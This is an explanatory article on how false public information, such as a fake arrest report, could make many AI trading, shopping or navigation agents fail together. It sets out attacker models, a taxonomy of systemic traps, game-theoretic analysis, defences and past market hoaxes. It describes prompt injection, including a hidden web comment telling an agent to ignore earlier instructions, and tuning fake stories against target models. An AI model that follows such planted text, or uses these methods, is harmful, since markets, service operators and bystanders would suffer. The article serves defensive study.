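# Manipulating public information to make many AI agents fail together

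## What the attack is and how it differs from hijacking one agent

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as trading, buying or browsing, with little human involvement in each step. Many agents read the same public sources, such as news sites, social media, price feeds and product listings. Someone who publishes false or slanted content in those sources can influence many agents at once, and the agents' combined reactions can cause a market crash, an overloaded service or a breakdown of cooperation. The attacker does not have to break into any agent, and each agent may be doing what its owner set it up to do. Researchers have described the attack in theory and reproduced parts of it in simulations and laboratory tests. As of December 2026, they have not documented a large, deliberate attack of this kind on AI agents in the real world.

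Stock trading gives the simplest example. Suppose ten thousand people have each given an agent a small brokerage account and told it to follow the news and sell their shares in any company that runs into trouble. A false post on X then reports that police have arrested the chief executive of a company they own shares in. The agents read it within minutes of each other and sell. No single sale is large enough to move the price, but the total may be. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a trading agent with $20,000 to spend and found that a planted story led it to commit about $16,000. Ten thousand trades of that size come to $160 million, which is a small fraction of a day's trading in Apple shares but could overwhelm trading in a much smaller company's shares before anyone could deny the story.

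Accounts of this kind already exist. Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, reported in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May, and announced its own agents that can trade for a customer around the clock. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The account figure doesn't show how many of these agents trade on headlines or hold the same shares. Still, brokers are now building the conditions the attack needs, with many small accounts running on very few models.

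### What the agents have to have in common

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent by its loop, in which the model repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. Some agents in experiments are simpler. Wang and Saxena's trader is 130 lines of Python that call a model once per decision. The important feature for the attack is that no person approves the trade before it happens.

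The false arrest report works as a public signal, meaning information that many agents see and that each can expect the others to see. An agent may sell because it treats the report as true, or because it predicts that others who saw it will sell and tries to sell first. If the attacker sent the same report privately to every agent, only the first reason would apply.

The attack also requires correlated behaviour, which means that agents make the same choice at about the same time because they share models, data or rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says the likely cause is that few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a small number of similar models will probably underlie a great many products. It warns that this could amplify the instability that arises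 when traders with similar strategies act on a common signal, even where the agents look diverse from outside.

A collective action failure occurs when choices that each member of a group had reason to make lead to a bad outcome for the group. Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example, an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table. In the trading example, selling quickly is a reasonable response to a report that may be true, but when all the agents do it, they all get a poor price for shares in a sound company. Unlike the restaurant problem, which needs no attacker, the trading problem begins when someone makes up an arrest.

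### The attacker's position

Wang and Saxena assume the weakest attacker they can define, one who can only post text in a public channel that the agents' news software reads, such as X, Reddit, an investor forum or a fake press-release service. The attacker does not know which model an agent runs on or what its owner has told it, and cannot change its code, training data or instructions. The attacker also does not hijack anything, unlike the hoaxers who briefly sank US share prices in 2013 after hijacking the Associated Press's Twitter account.

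The attack relies most on the assumption that the post reaches the agents. News software often passes on only the top few headlines about each company per day, and a post that nobody shares may never be among them. Reaching thousands of agents is also different from reaching one. Wang and Saxena's benchmark measures individual trading decisions. They extend the result to many portfolios by arguing that agents with the same feed and nearly the same rules will respond to one post in the same way. That is plausible, but a claim about populations of agents needs separate evidence.

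They also give the attacker no money and no brokerage account. Without these, the attacker can still do damage but can't profit from it. To gain from a fall in the price, an attacker would first have to sell the stock short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

### Planted instructions and planted evidence

Most research on attacks against language-model agents concerns prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 preprint by Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a comment in a web page's code, invisible to human visitors, that tells an agent to ignore its earlier instructions and summarise the page as a five-star review. The agent then does the attacker's task instead of its owner's.

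Information injection means planting false or slanted evidence that an agent treats as fact, without giving it any instructions. The agent in the arrest example is still doing its owner's task when it acts on plausible fake news, because its owner told it to treat news as evidence and act on it. Wang and Saxena argue that this is why a trading agent with a firm goal tends to ignore planted commands but act on planted stories. In their tests, the average attack success rate (the share of trials in which the planted content changed the agent's decision) was 14% for prompt injection and 62% for fabricated news.

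The two attacks also need different defences. News items don't normally tell readers to ignore previous instructions, so a filter can look for text of that sort. It can't detect a false report that "police have arrested the chief executive" in the same way, because a true report would use the same words. Wang and Saxena conclude that the useful clues are outside the content, in the agent's own market position or in provenance, a record of where content came from and who published it. A related safeguard is corroboration, which means requiring a second, independent source before acting on a claim. In an earlier review of 15 academic designs for trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that checked both where a story came from and whether other outlets had reported it.

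Prompt injection and the attack in the trading example also harm different people. If a planted instruction makes an agent email its owner's files to a stranger, that owner suffers the whole harm, whether or not other agents fall for the same trick. If only one agent sells on the false arrest report, its owner loses little, because the price hardly moves and the agent can buy the shares back. The price crashes only if many agents sell at once, and the crash also hurts shareholders who have never used an AI agent.

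This contrast is not quite the same as the one between instructions and evidence. An attacker could plant a single instruction that thousands of agents obey, which might also cause a crash. That would be hijacking on a large scale, and each agent's log would show it departing from its task, whereas the logs after the false report of an arrest show every agent following its instructions.

For this reason, no single company is well placed to notice the problem. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from agent interactions beyond any one organisation's controls, and they expect failures across whole populations of agents where these meet on the open internet with no governing authority. Hammond and colleagues say that developers mostly test their systems in isolation, though a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. A broker could test its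 agent on a thousand fake headlines and learn how often it accepts them as true, but not what happens when its competitors' agents accept the same headline in the same minute.

### The taxonomy in *AI Agent Traps*

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described most of the elements of this attack in a survey. They sorted failures among AI agents into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be) and collusion (agents cooperate where society wants them to compete). They also discussed shared models, common signals and hostile actors, but in separate chapters. *AI Agent Traps* combines these elements into a deliberate attack. Two of its five researchers, Franklin and his colleague Joel Leibo, also worked on the survey.

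Franklin and colleagues classify traps by which part of an agent's operation the planted content targets. Five of their six classes concern a single agent or its human overseer: what the agent perceives, how it reasons, what it remembers, what it does, and how the overseer judges the result. The remaining class is the systemic trap, which is content placed in a shared environment to cause failure through the combined behaviour of many agents.

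Franklin and colleagues call the attacker's method "adversarial mechanism design". In economics, mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game, such as an auction, so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants. Here, the attacker arranges what the agents see so that each agent's sensible response leads the group to a destructive equilibrium, a bad state that no agent can escape by changing only its own behaviour. The term doesn't quite fit an attacker who can only publish information, because such an attacker changes what the agents believe but leaves the rules and real payoffs alone. Economists would call this information design, which Hammond and colleagues also discuss as a remedy that could help agents cooperate.

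Franklin and colleagues distinguish five kinds of systemic trap.

A congestion trap sends many similar agents after the same limited resource at the same time. An attacker might advertise a web page as a source of uniquely valuable data, so that thousands of data-collecting agents request it together and knock the site offline. This would look to the site's operator like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately floods a server with traffic, but each agent would be making a legitimate request for data.

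In an interdependence cascade, each agent's reaction gives the next agent a reason to react. For example, a fabricated financial report makes a few agents sell, the price slips, and agents with rules about falling prices then sell too. The model for this is the 2010 Flash Crash in US shares. A flash crash is a steep price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. Franklin and colleagues classify a fake headline that triggers a sell-off as congestion and a fake financial report as a cascade, so the two categories overlap. The main difference is that congestion involves only the agents that saw the planted content, whereas a cascade can also draw in agents that never read it.

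In tacit collusion, competitors coordinate through a public signal without contacting each other. For example, a falsified index of consumer demand could cue rival shops' pricing agents to raise prices together. This case fits the idea of a collective action failure less well, because the shops gain at their customers' expense.

Compositional fragment traps split harmful content across several sources. Each piece looks harmless to the agent that reads it, and the harm appears only when a group of agents combines what it has gathered. The combined pieces typically form a planted instruction, so this kind of attack is closer to hijacking than to false evidence.

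In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent participants, for instance by running a hundred fake reviewers whose ratings steer shopping agents towards a single product. The fake participants may act as a committed minority, a small group that pushes one choice whatever the others do. This takes more work than publishing a single post, because the false identities have to join the group and keep up the pretence.

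Franklin has sent mixed messages about the strength of the evidence. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, quotes his post on X: "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks." The preprint is more cautious. It describes systemic traps as "a more theoretical attack surface" that Franklin and colleagues expect to emerge as economies of agents grow, and it calls the fragment type more hypothetical still. The support for fragments is indirect and comes from studies of hidden triggers split across the parts of a prompt or the turns of a conversation. For congestion, cascades and collusion, the preprint relies mainly on game theory, older trading and pricing algorithms, and the 2010 crash. The preprint is the better guide, because a laboratory demonstration that fake participants can sway a small group of language models is a real result but falls far short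 of showing that someone can crash a market.

### Who might do it, and why

Short sellers have the clearest motive. In the sequence Wang and Saxena describe, the attacker sells the stock short, publishes the bad news, and buys the shares back after the agents have sold. Wang and Saxena also note that fabricated text now costs almost nothing to produce, so an attacker can fail many times for each success. The main expense is the market position, which also leaves records with a broker.

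Other attackers would not need one. A company could invent a safety problem with a rival's product so that shopping agents buy elsewhere, or overload the rival's website by steering many agents to it on its busiest day. A vandal would want only the disruption. A hostile state might want it too, and would value being able to deny involvement, since the visible damage would come from thousands of legitimate accounts in other people's names. These cases are extrapolations. The motives Franklin and colleagues list are for agent traps in general: businesses want covert product endorsements, criminals want private data, and states want to spread misinformation.

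Intent separates all of these from an accident. A newspaper that reported an arrest but named the wrong executive could set off the same sales, and the agents would have no way to tell the mistake from a lie. The difference matters legally, and regulators already treat false posts meant to move share prices as market manipulation. But Franklin and colleagues note that if a compromised agent commits a financial crime, nobody yet knows how to divide liability between its operator, the company that built the model and the owner of the website that misled it. Liability for a crash that began with the false arrest report would be even harder to assign, because no agent would have been compromised.

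## Theory: how a false public signal can make individually sensible choices add up to harm

If the logs show that every agent followed its instructions, the harm must come from how their choices combine. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, had models of this long before AI agents existed. Franklin and colleagues draw on these models when they describe systemic traps as artificially created social dilemmas, or collective action problems. That description covers three different mechanisms: shared deception, coordination failure and social dilemmas in the strict sense.

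### Deception, runs and dilemmas

In shared deception, all the agents are wrong about the same fact. If they all believe an open bridge is closed, they all take the long way round, and any of them would turn back if it learned the truth.

A coordination failure occurs when a situation has at least two stable outcomes and a group ends up in the worse one because each member expects the others to act in ways that lead to it. In a bank run, the usual example, a depositor who withdraws money because everyone else is doing so may be right about every fact, including that the bank was sound that morning.

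In a social dilemma, each member gains by doing what harms the group, whatever the others do. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses the standard example, a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that is multiplied and divided equally among them. Suppose three agents hold 10 coins each and the pot doubles. If all three pay in everything, each gets 20 coins back. If one keeps its coins while the other two pay, it ends up with about 23 and they get about 13 each. If all three keep their coins, each ends up with only 10.

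One way to tell the mechanisms apart is to ask what would happen if the truth came out.

| Mechanism | What a false signal does | What an agent does if it alone learns the truth | Whether a public correction ends the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared deception | Gives many agents the same wrong belief | Changes its choice and gains by it | Yes, once the agents read and believe it |
| Coordination failure | Makes each agent expect the others to act | Often acts as before, because the others still will | Only if each agent expects the others to trust it |
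| Social dilemma | Draws more agents in, or makes overuse look more rewarding | Still overuses whatever is really worth having | Only the part of the harm that the signal added |

Coordination failures and social dilemmas are collective action failures in the strict sense, because they can happen even when agents are well informed. Shared deception, in which many agents believe the same false information, is a collective action failure only in the looser sense that each agent had reason to act on what it had read.

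False signals are least effective in a pure social dilemma. If withholding cooperation is an agent's best choice whatever the others do, a rumour about the others cannot change that choice. An attacker can still draw more agents into the dilemma, as a congestion trap does. Each request to the advertised website takes an agent almost no effort, so no agent has a reason to hold back. When the same agents meet repeatedly, the dilemma can become a coordination problem, because each may cooperate for as long as the others do. A false report that others have started to cheat could then end their cooperation.

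### A false road closure

In a congestion game, an option gets worse as more players choose it. Suppose 2,000 driving agents choose each morning between road A and road B, and a road with n agents on it takes 10 + n/100 minutes. If 1,200 agents take road A, they need 22 minutes while those on road B need 18, so some will switch to road B. The switching stops when each road carries 1,000 agents and every trip takes 20 minutes. Traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, in which all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is quicker.

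Now suppose an attacker falsely posts that road B is closed. If all 2,000 agents believe it, they all take road A and need 30 minutes. Any agent that knew road B was open could drive down it, empty, in just over 10 minutes, so this is not an equilibrium of the real road network.

If 1,500 agents believe the post, they all take road A and need 25 minutes. The other 500 take road B and need 15, so the average is 22.5. If 1,000 or fewer believe it, nobody loses any time, because the informed agents shift to road B until both roads take 20 minutes again. Above 1,000, the average delay grows with the square of the excess, so an attacker who fools just over half the agents causes almost no delay. A hundred extra believers add six seconds to the average trip, 500 add two and a half minutes, and 1,000 add ten minutes.

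False information can even improve traffic. Suppose instead that road A takes n/100 minutes when n agents use it, and road B always takes 20. Road A is never the slower choice, so all 2,000 agents take it and each needs 20 minutes. If half of them took road B, they would be no worse off and the other half would arrive in 10 minutes. This is a social dilemma, and a false report that road A is closed would solve it if it fooled exactly half the agents, cutting the average trip to 15 minutes. *Strategic Information Attacks on Incentive-Compatible Navigational Recommendations in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2023) describes the same effect in a model of navigation services and calls it the "Resilience Paradox". In that model, attacks across the whole network made congestion worse, but an attack on particular roads with invented travel demand could lower total travel time. An attacker who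 wants to cause congestion therefore has to know where false information would do harm.

### An attacker that learns from the traffic

Pan and Zhu (2022), in *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games*, model an attack on a navigation platform as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The attacker leads by falsifying the traffic and demand data that reach the platform. The drivers then settle into the equilibrium that fits the false data, which Pan and Zhu call the poisoned Wardrop equilibrium. The attacker weighs the delay it causes against the size of the falsification. It also shifts traffic between roads in the data without changing the totals, so checking the totals would not reveal the falsification.

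Pan and Zhu measure the damage with a version of the price of anarchy, the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes divided by the lowest total that any assignment of routes could achieve. In the example where road B always takes 20 minutes, this ratio is 20 divided by 15, or 4/3. Without an attack, that is also the highest ratio possible on any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

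They then simulated an evacuation of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, in which 34,200 people travel to shelters each day for a month. The attacker makes small random changes to the data, observes the total travel time, and adjusts the falsification to increase it. The poisoned ratio had passed 4 after 15 days and settled near 3.6 from day 20, with most of the excess traffic on a few roads. The comparison with 4/3 is loose because the simulation uses a curved formula for travel times, which allows the ratio to exceed 4/3 even without an attack.

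This attacker is also much stronger than one who can only publish a post, because it can change the platform's incoming data several times a day and see the result each time. But the advantage of moving first against followers who respond predictably carries over to AI agents. Someone planning to plant a false news story could test dozens of versions on the same commercial model that the target agents use, and publish only the one that worked best.

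### Runs that need few believers, or none

Banks promise depositors cash on demand but lend most of the money out for years. In the standard model of bank runs (Diamond and Dybvig, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, 1983), this arrangement has more than one equilibrium, and one of them is a run.

Suppose a hundred depositors each put $100 into a bank, which lends out the whole $10,000. The loans will pay back $11,000 in a year but would fetch only $7,000 if the bank had to sell them today. If everyone waits, each depositor gets $110. If everyone withdraws, the bank pays the first 70 in the queue and the other 30 get nothing. The bank has to sell about $143 of loans to pay out each $100, so a depositor who waits gets more than $100 if up to 17 others withdraw, but less if 18 or more do. Each depositor's best choice therefore depends on how many others they expect to withdraw.

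Suppose an attacker publishes a false report that the bank is insolvent, and 18 depositors believe it. The other 82 may know that the report is false, but once they expect those 18 to withdraw, they have good reason to withdraw too. The informed depositors therefore amplify the mistakes of the deceived ones, whereas the informed drivers in the two-road example offset them. Economists call choices like the depositors' strategic complements, because one person's action makes the same action more attractive to others. Choices like the drivers' are strategic substitutes, because one person's action makes the same action less attractive to others. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, asked whether sophisticated or naive agents have disproportionate influence when actions are complements. In this example the naive ones do, since 18 of them can prompt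 enough withdrawals to empty the bank.

The run can happen even if all 100 depositors know that the report is false. If each expects at least 18 others to withdraw because of it, they will all withdraw and all turn out to have been right. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* quotes Douglas Diamond: "even sunspots could cause runs if everyone believed that they did."

The term "sunspots" comes from *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983), where it means any random event that has no effect on people's tastes, their possessions or what the economy can produce. Cass and Shell asked whether such an event could still change who ends up with what, even if everyone is rational and agrees on how likely the event is. It can, but only if some people are unable to trade beforehand in contracts that pay out depending on the event. In their model, this happens because those people have not been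 born yet. No one in the model makes a mistake by responding to the event, because it does change prices, though only because people respond to it.

This shows that a meaningless signal can move an economy, but not that it usually will. Cass and Shell's economy always has another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the sunspots, and their theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will choose. Money and Banking notes that sunspots generally do not cause runs. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the depositors, goes further and argues that explaining modern runs by sunspots can mislead policymakers. In that simulation, closer connections among a bank's depositors made withdrawal cascades more likely and faster under the same financial stress. The connections amplified a weakness that the bank already had. This suggests that an attacker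 would do better with a plausible story about a bank already in trouble than with an arbitrary signal about a healthy one.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested whether language models start runs without an attacker. In each episode, fifteen copies of one model acted as bank depositors over twelve rounds. They could not communicate, and each saw only its own position and the bank's overall condition in the previous round. The bank would have survived if every depositor had stayed, but it failed in 77% of episodes, and in every episode with four of the seven models tested. In a second game, where lenders decide in turn whether to renew a loan, 83% of episodes ended in failure. Only 23% did in a crowdfunding game, where a backer who hesitates does no immediate damage. Each withdrawal from the bank, by contrast, leaves less for the depositors who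 stay.

These percentages aren't estimates of how often a real bank would fail, because Fu and colleagues designed the games so that either outcome was possible. They do suggest that current models don't reliably reach the good equilibrium by themselves. An attacker could do little extra damage in a game that already fails 77% of the time, so the greater risk is where agents normally reach the good equilibrium.

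### Why rational agents give public news too much weight

In the bank example, theory allows two outcomes and doesn't predict which one a false report will produce. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) uses a model with only one equilibrium, so we can calculate how much a public signal shifts a crowd's actions.

Each agent in the model chooses a number, such as the price it is willing to put on a share. It wants this number to be close to both the true value and the numbers that other agents choose. The strength of its wish to match the others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Every agent sees the same public signal and its own private signal, each equal to the true value plus a random error. The public signal has precision a and each private signal has precision b, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

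An agent that cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). In Morris and Shin's equilibrium, it gives a weight of

a / (a + b(1 − r))

and puts the rest on its private signal. With a = b = 1 and r = 0.8, the weight on the public signal is 0.83, against 0.5 for plain inference. Suppose a share is really worth $100, the private signals average $100, and a false public report points to $80. Agents that only wanted the truth would put the price at $90 on average. Agents that also want to match each other put it at about $83.

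The difference comes from what each agent expects of the others. When the public and private signals are equally precise, an agent gives the public signal a weight of one half in its own estimate of the value. To guess the others' estimates, the agent reasons that they have all seen the public signal but not its private one, so it gives the public signal a weight of three quarters. In its guess about their guesses, the weight is seven eighths, and it keeps rising towards one with each further level of guessing because only the public signal is common to everyone.

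Morris and Shin call this overreaction and stress that it requires no irrationality. It is also a collective action failure. In their model, one agent's gain from matching the others is another's loss, so the group's total payoff depends only on how close the agents' actions are to the truth. The average squared error in this example is 0.72 in equilibrium. It would be 0.5 if every agent used the weights of plain inference, but an agent that switched to those weights alone would lower its own payoff.

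Having many agents offers no protection either, because errors in their private signals cancel out across a large population but an error in the public signal does not. Hadfield and Koh (2025) similarly argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI shoppers' mistakes leave prices undistorted only if each shopper is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. They expect copies of the same agent to make correlated mistakes, and mention that manipulation by a third party could also break these conditions. The average error of 10,000 agents is typically about 1% of an individual error if their errors are independent, but about 32% if the errors have a correlation of just 0.1.

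Morris and Shin also drew a more contested conclusion, that more accurate public information can make a group worse off. This can happen only when r is above 0.5 and private information is at least eight times as precise as public information, with the exact threshold depending on r. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model therefore supports transparency. That dispute is about how much central banks should publish and doesn't affect the formula for the weight.

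A more important assumption here is that the agents know how reliable the public signal is. An attacker can break it by planting a false story on a respected site, because agents may credit the story with the site's reliability. Agents that suspect this can lower their estimate of a. If they cut it from 1 to 0.25, the weight they put on the public signal drops from 0.83 to 0.56. That is still well above the 0.2 that inference alone would give, because the agents also want to match each other.

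The effect reverses when agents want to differ from each other, as drivers do. Morris and Shin show that agents then give too much weight to their private information, because acting on it keeps them away from the crowd. If the wish to differ is as strong as the wish to match was above, the public signal's share of the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.36. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) also finds, for a broader class of games, that wanting to match others (complementarity) makes agents more sensitive to public information and the total outcome more volatile.

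Share trading has both features. An agent that must sell soon, because its rules or its lender require it to cut losses, has reason to sell before the others do. An agent with spare cash and a long horizon has reason to buy when others have pushed the price too low. How far the price falls after a false report of an arrest depends largely on which kind of agent has more money to trade with at that moment.

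### Signals that keep agents in step

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in the 1970s that a signal can be useful to rational players even if it carries no information about the world. A traffic light, for example, does not reflect road conditions, but a driver who sees green goes ahead because the drivers on the cross street see red and will stop. Obeying the light is best for each driver as long as the others obey it. Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, and the light is the correlation device.

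*Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (1987) linked this idea to Cass and Shell's work on sunspots. In its model economy, sunspots can produce an otherwise impossible outcome only if people observe them differently, as drivers on crossing streets see different traffic-light colours. So a signal everyone sees identically, such as a headline, can at most select among outcomes the economy already allowed. An attacker can use a headline to push such a system from a good equilibrium to a bad one only if the bad one already exists.

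Tacit collusion works by this kind of selection. Suppose two rival shops each earn $100 a day if both charge high prices and $60 if both charge low ones. A shop that undercuts a rival's high price earns $150 that day and leaves the rival with $20. If they competed for only one day, both would charge low prices, and no signal could change that. Because they compete every day, a shop that undercuts gains $50 once and then loses $40 a day for as long as the rival responds with low prices. The prospect of that loss can keep both shops' prices high, but neither shop wants to be the first to raise them. A public index of consumer demand lets them raise prices together if both shops' pricing agents do so when the index rises, and an attacker who falsifies the index can then choose when that happens.

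According to Franklin and colleagues, this trap works better when the shared signal is more precise and frequent. Such harm may also occur without an attacker. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high in laboratory games and in real markets, possibly because they stop exploring alternatives too early.

### What limits the damage

Most of the analysis so far applies to agents that react to a signal in one predictable way. Agents that anticipate each other's reactions can reduce the harm from an attack on a congested resource. In the example of the two equal roads, suppose the false post says that an accident has added five minutes to road A. If every agent simply avoids road A, all 2,000 crowd onto road B and need 30 minutes. If they believe the post but also anticipate the crowd, they stop switching once the two roads seem equally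 slow. This leaves 1,250 agents on road B and 750 on road A, with an average trip of 20.6 minutes. The agents believe the post in both cases, but it does about a sixteenth as much damage when they anticipate the crowd. In a bank run, anticipating the crowd has the opposite effect, because informed depositors join in when they expect others to withdraw.

Private information makes runs harder to start. Morris and Shin point to the theory of global games, in which each player has a slightly different estimate of the underlying situation. If these private estimates are accurate enough compared with the public information, only one outcome is possible for any given condition of the bank, and depositors run only when that condition is worse than some threshold. An irrelevant signal can then no longer switch the outcome, though a report about the bank can still shift the threshold. It is uncertain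 whether language models reason like this. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of how language models coordinate when their public information is corrupted, treats such theories as useful reference points that do not establish how the models form beliefs. Agents that read the same feeds also have little private information. In Morris and Shin's formula, cutting b, the precision of private information, from 1 to 0.25 raises the weight on the public signal from 0.83 to 0.95.

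Random choice protects against crowding too. If each of the 2,000 agents tossed a coin every morning, each road would carry close to 1,000 of them, and the unevenness would add less than a second to the average trip. The tosses would have to be independent, and an agent that believed road B was closed would not toss a coin. Learning can produce a similar balance. In *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, Zambrano analyses the El Farol problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it isn't crowded. (The minority game, where players win by being on the less popular side, grew out of this problem.) In the simulation Zambrano examines, the agents use rules of thumb to predict attendance from past attendance, yet the overall pattern resembles random choice with the right probabilities.

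Slack raises the number of agents an attacker has to move. If the bank in the earlier example kept $3,000 in cash and lent out only $7,000, a depositor who waited would still come out ahead after as many as 42 withdrawals, up from 17. However, the return when nothing goes wrong would fall from $10 to $7. Other protections change the rules. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) discusses contracts that let a bank suspend withdrawals, and government policies that can rule out self-fulfilling runs. The best-known such policy is deposit insurance, which gives depositors no reason to hurry because they will be repaid in any case. Fu and colleagues found that a private arrangement could provide some of the same protection. When they let their AI depositors form coalitions whose members could leave only after giving notice, the share of bank-run episodes that failed dropped from 77% to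 26%. Across the arrangements they tried, success depended on getting broad commitment early, before defensive withdrawals began to prompt more withdrawals.

When agents repeat the same choice, the effect of an attack usually weakens over time. *On the Resilience of Traffic Networks under Non-Equilibrium Learning* (2022) models a navigation system after a single false disturbance and finds that the system's ordinary updating from experience pulls traffic back towards equilibrium. An agent that takes the wrong road one day can choose a better one the next, but a depositor whose bank has failed or an agent that sold its shares at the bottom of a crash cannot correct the mistake this way.

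## The record with people: hoaxes, false traffic reports and influence campaigns

False public signals have already influenced crowds of people and the simpler trading programs that came before AI agents. Financial markets have the best records, because exchanges log every trade and investigators can match a fall in prices to the minute when a false story appeared. The four best-known hoaxes had very different effects.

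### Four market hoaxes

| Hoax | Where it appeared | Fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex in trouble, August 25, 2000 | A press-release service, then news headlines | 59% of the share price, or $2.2 billion, in 16 minutes | The same day, after a trading halt |
| White House explosions, April 23, 2013 | The Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account | About 1% of the US market, or $136 billion, in two to three minutes | Four to ten minutes |
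| Free insulin from Eli Lilly, November 10, 2022 | A fake company account on Twitter | 4% to 5% of the share price, perhaps for other reasons | Partial, by the following Monday |
| Pentagon explosion, May 22, 2023 | Facebook, then many Twitter accounts | About 0.3% of the US market in three minutes | Two to three minutes |

The Emulex hoax most resembles the false arrest report in the trading example. According to a complaint by the SEC (2000), the US securities regulator, a 23-year-old student named Mark Jakob sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a California technology company, at about $80. The price then rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. Jakob pretended to act for Emulex and emailed a release to Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had recently worked. The release stated that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating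 its accounts, and that a reported profit was really a loss.

Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning, but the steep fall began only after 10:13, when a news service repeated the claims in a headline. The SEC (2001) reported that the price then dropped from $103.94 to $43 before Nasdaq learned of the hoax and stopped trading. Most of the damage seems to have come after an outlet with more readers repeated the claims.

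Jakob made more than $241,000 by closing his short position just before the halt and by buying shares for the rebound. The shares closed at $105.75, slightly above their price before the headline, but the recovery didn't help investors who had sold on the way down. The FBI arrested Jakob within a week, and the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records a prison term of 44 months.

In 2013 hoaxers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account, which traders already trusted, so they did not need another outlet to repeat their story. They tweeted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility, and prosecutors accused one of its members, according to the US Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian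 Electronic Army*. The Dow Jones index fell 143 points in two minutes and had recovered fully ten minutes after the tweet, according to *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, an Associated Press story published by Dawn. The Trade puts the recovery at four minutes. Oil prices also fell, while gold and US government bonds rose, although the tweet mentioned none of them.

The Eli Lilly case is much weaker evidence. Pranksters paid $8 a month for a Twitter badge that had previously marked accounts as genuine (Fortune, 2022), then announced in the drug company's name that insulin would be free. According to 340B Report, the company's share price fell within 20 minutes of the tweet, on a Thursday. *A fake Eli Lilly tweet drove its stock down* (Mendoza, 2022) dates a fall of more than 5% to Friday, after the company had disowned the tweet, and adds that shares in two other insulin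 makers fell by about as much. If Mendoza's dates are right, few sellers can have believed that insulin would be free. They may have feared a backlash over insulin prices, which the tweet had brought back to public attention, or something unrelated may have lowered share prices across the industry.

The timing in the Pentagon case is clearer, but the effect was tiny. An image of smoke beside the building, probably AI-generated, first appeared on Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Hurst (2023), in *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion...*, lists a fake Bloomberg account and the Russian state network RT among those that spread it on Twitter. NBC Palm Springs' *Verified Twitter accounts share fake image of explosion near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) reports that an Indian television network then broadcast the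 story, relying on RT. A trader looking for a second source would therefore have found several, but none was independent because they all repeated the same image.

DP Tribune's *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter*, a copy of a Fox Business story, reports that the S&P 500 share index fell 0.26% between 10:06 and 10:09 and was back in positive territory by 10:11. The local fire department did not deny the explosion until 10:27, so traders had evidently stopped believing it before the denial. Snopes says only that the picture may have caused the dip, and a movement this small could be a coincidence.

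The famous market hoaxes are mostly ones that worked, because a false post that moves no price rarely makes the news. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often market hoaxes work.

### People and programs in the 2013 crash

Some trading programs were already processing news stories in 2013, making them the closest predecessors of AI trading agents. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services that scored the words in news stories as good or bad for a share, and software that had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009. In the Associated Press story, the consultant Irene Aldridge said that many systems simply counted positive and negative words without any filter.

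It's less clear that these programs started the sell-off. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought that people made the first trades and that programs designed to follow the market then joined in. Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading, thought that computers may have sold in response to the tweet itself.

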